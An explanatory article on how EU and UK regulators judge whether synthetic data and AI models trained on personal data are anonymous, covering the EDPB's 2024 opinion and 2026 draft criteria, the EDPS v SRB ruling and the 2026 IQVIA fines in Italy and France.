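In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the board rejected the idea that an AI model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data from it, or obtain such data by querying it, even accidentally. National regulators decide case by case. The board lists membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the relevant attacks but, as Ganev and De Cristofaro point out, does not specify what access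 or background knowledge testers should assume.

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 rename the criteria No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are anonymous, while failing any of them leads to further analysis. The guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy (2026) reports that they were open for comment until 30 October.

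No Record Isolation resembles k-anonymity. It requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single individual, and the EDPB says evaluators can generally check this from the released data alone. For edited records, this means k must be at least 2 across all columns. For synthetic data, whether the criterion is met depends on whether a unique row relates to a real person, which nobody can tell from the table alone.

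The EDPB discusses synthetic data and AI models mainly under the No Inference criterion, because both represent correlations in the original data. An inference violates it only if the inference concerns a specific person, could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the released data, and was not available from knowledge of the wider population. In one example, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank can apply this pattern to a new customer without turning the old records into personal data.

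The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference relies on someone's record by producing the release twice, with and without that record. If the inference works only with the record, the release relates to that person. Differential privacy and shadow-model attacks use the same comparison, but k-anonymity does not.

An attack's average performance is also a poor measure of anonymity under the draft. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack can be effective even if it works against only one person. However, the attacker must be able to tell when a guess is right. The EDPB does not count it as a violation if someone infers salaries for a whole organisation and gets one right, but cannot tell whose. The accuracy of an attack's most confident guesses is therefore closer to the legal test than its average accuracy or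 AUC.

### Anonymous to whom?

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks (*EDPS v SRB*). The board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the board still had to inform the shareholders and creditors about any recipients of their data, because the data were personal for the board when it collected them.

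UK guidance is similar, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A synthetic table could therefore be anonymous for a distant university but personal data for the hospital that still has the training data. A public table has to be safe against everyone who can download it, including a patient's neighbours.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under its "Digital Omnibus", information would not become personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The proposal was still unsettled in July 2026, when *Context Is Not a Loophole* (digidata, 2026) criticised much of the opposition to it as legally poor. Digidata argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under more opaque arrangements.

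Regulators and researchers also disagree about motives. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the assurance company DNV describe a framework that weighs an attacker's opportunity, motivation and effort. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change, but it lets evaluators consider whether the data are valuable enough to make an attack worthwhile. The EDPB's approach is safer for a public table, because the table may still be available after any judgement about who would want to attack it is out of date.

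### The IQVIA fine and the missing threshold

On 23 September 2026, the Italian data protection regulator, the Garante, fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000* (2026) describes a database on about one million patients of 800 family doctors, which the company said was anonymous. Each patient had a permanent code that linked years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests to their year of birth, sex and location. The database also contained details that directly identified about 3,370 patients.

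IQVIA defended the database partly with a k-anonymity score. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that an assessment produced a final risk value of 3, which the company called low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. This clearly departs from the table in the 2014 opinion. Hennis also reports that the Garante treated failure on any one of the three criteria as decisive, which is stricter than the board's draft.

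Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserves the right to appeal. In May, the French regulator had fined another IQVIA company €5 million over two health databases (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). The regulator too rejected the argument that the data were anonymous, according to GRC Report's *France's Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA's Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*. Both cases show that a favourable score does not settle whether data are legally anonymous, but they concern real patients' records, so neither decides how regulators would treat a fully synthetic table.

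As of December 2026, neither EU nor UK regulators have set a value of k, an epsilon or an attack success rate below which data are legally anonymous. The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant" but gives no number. Digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the EDPB's draft also does not say when to use k-anonymity, differential privacy or synthetic data. Marshall says in the interview with SYNTHIA that this uncertainty makes institutions hesitate to share synthetic data and that clearer thresholds would help.

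A single legal threshold would be hard to choose, though, because the precision of a membership attack depends on what share of its targets are members. A limit on the attack's true or false positive rate would not account for that share.
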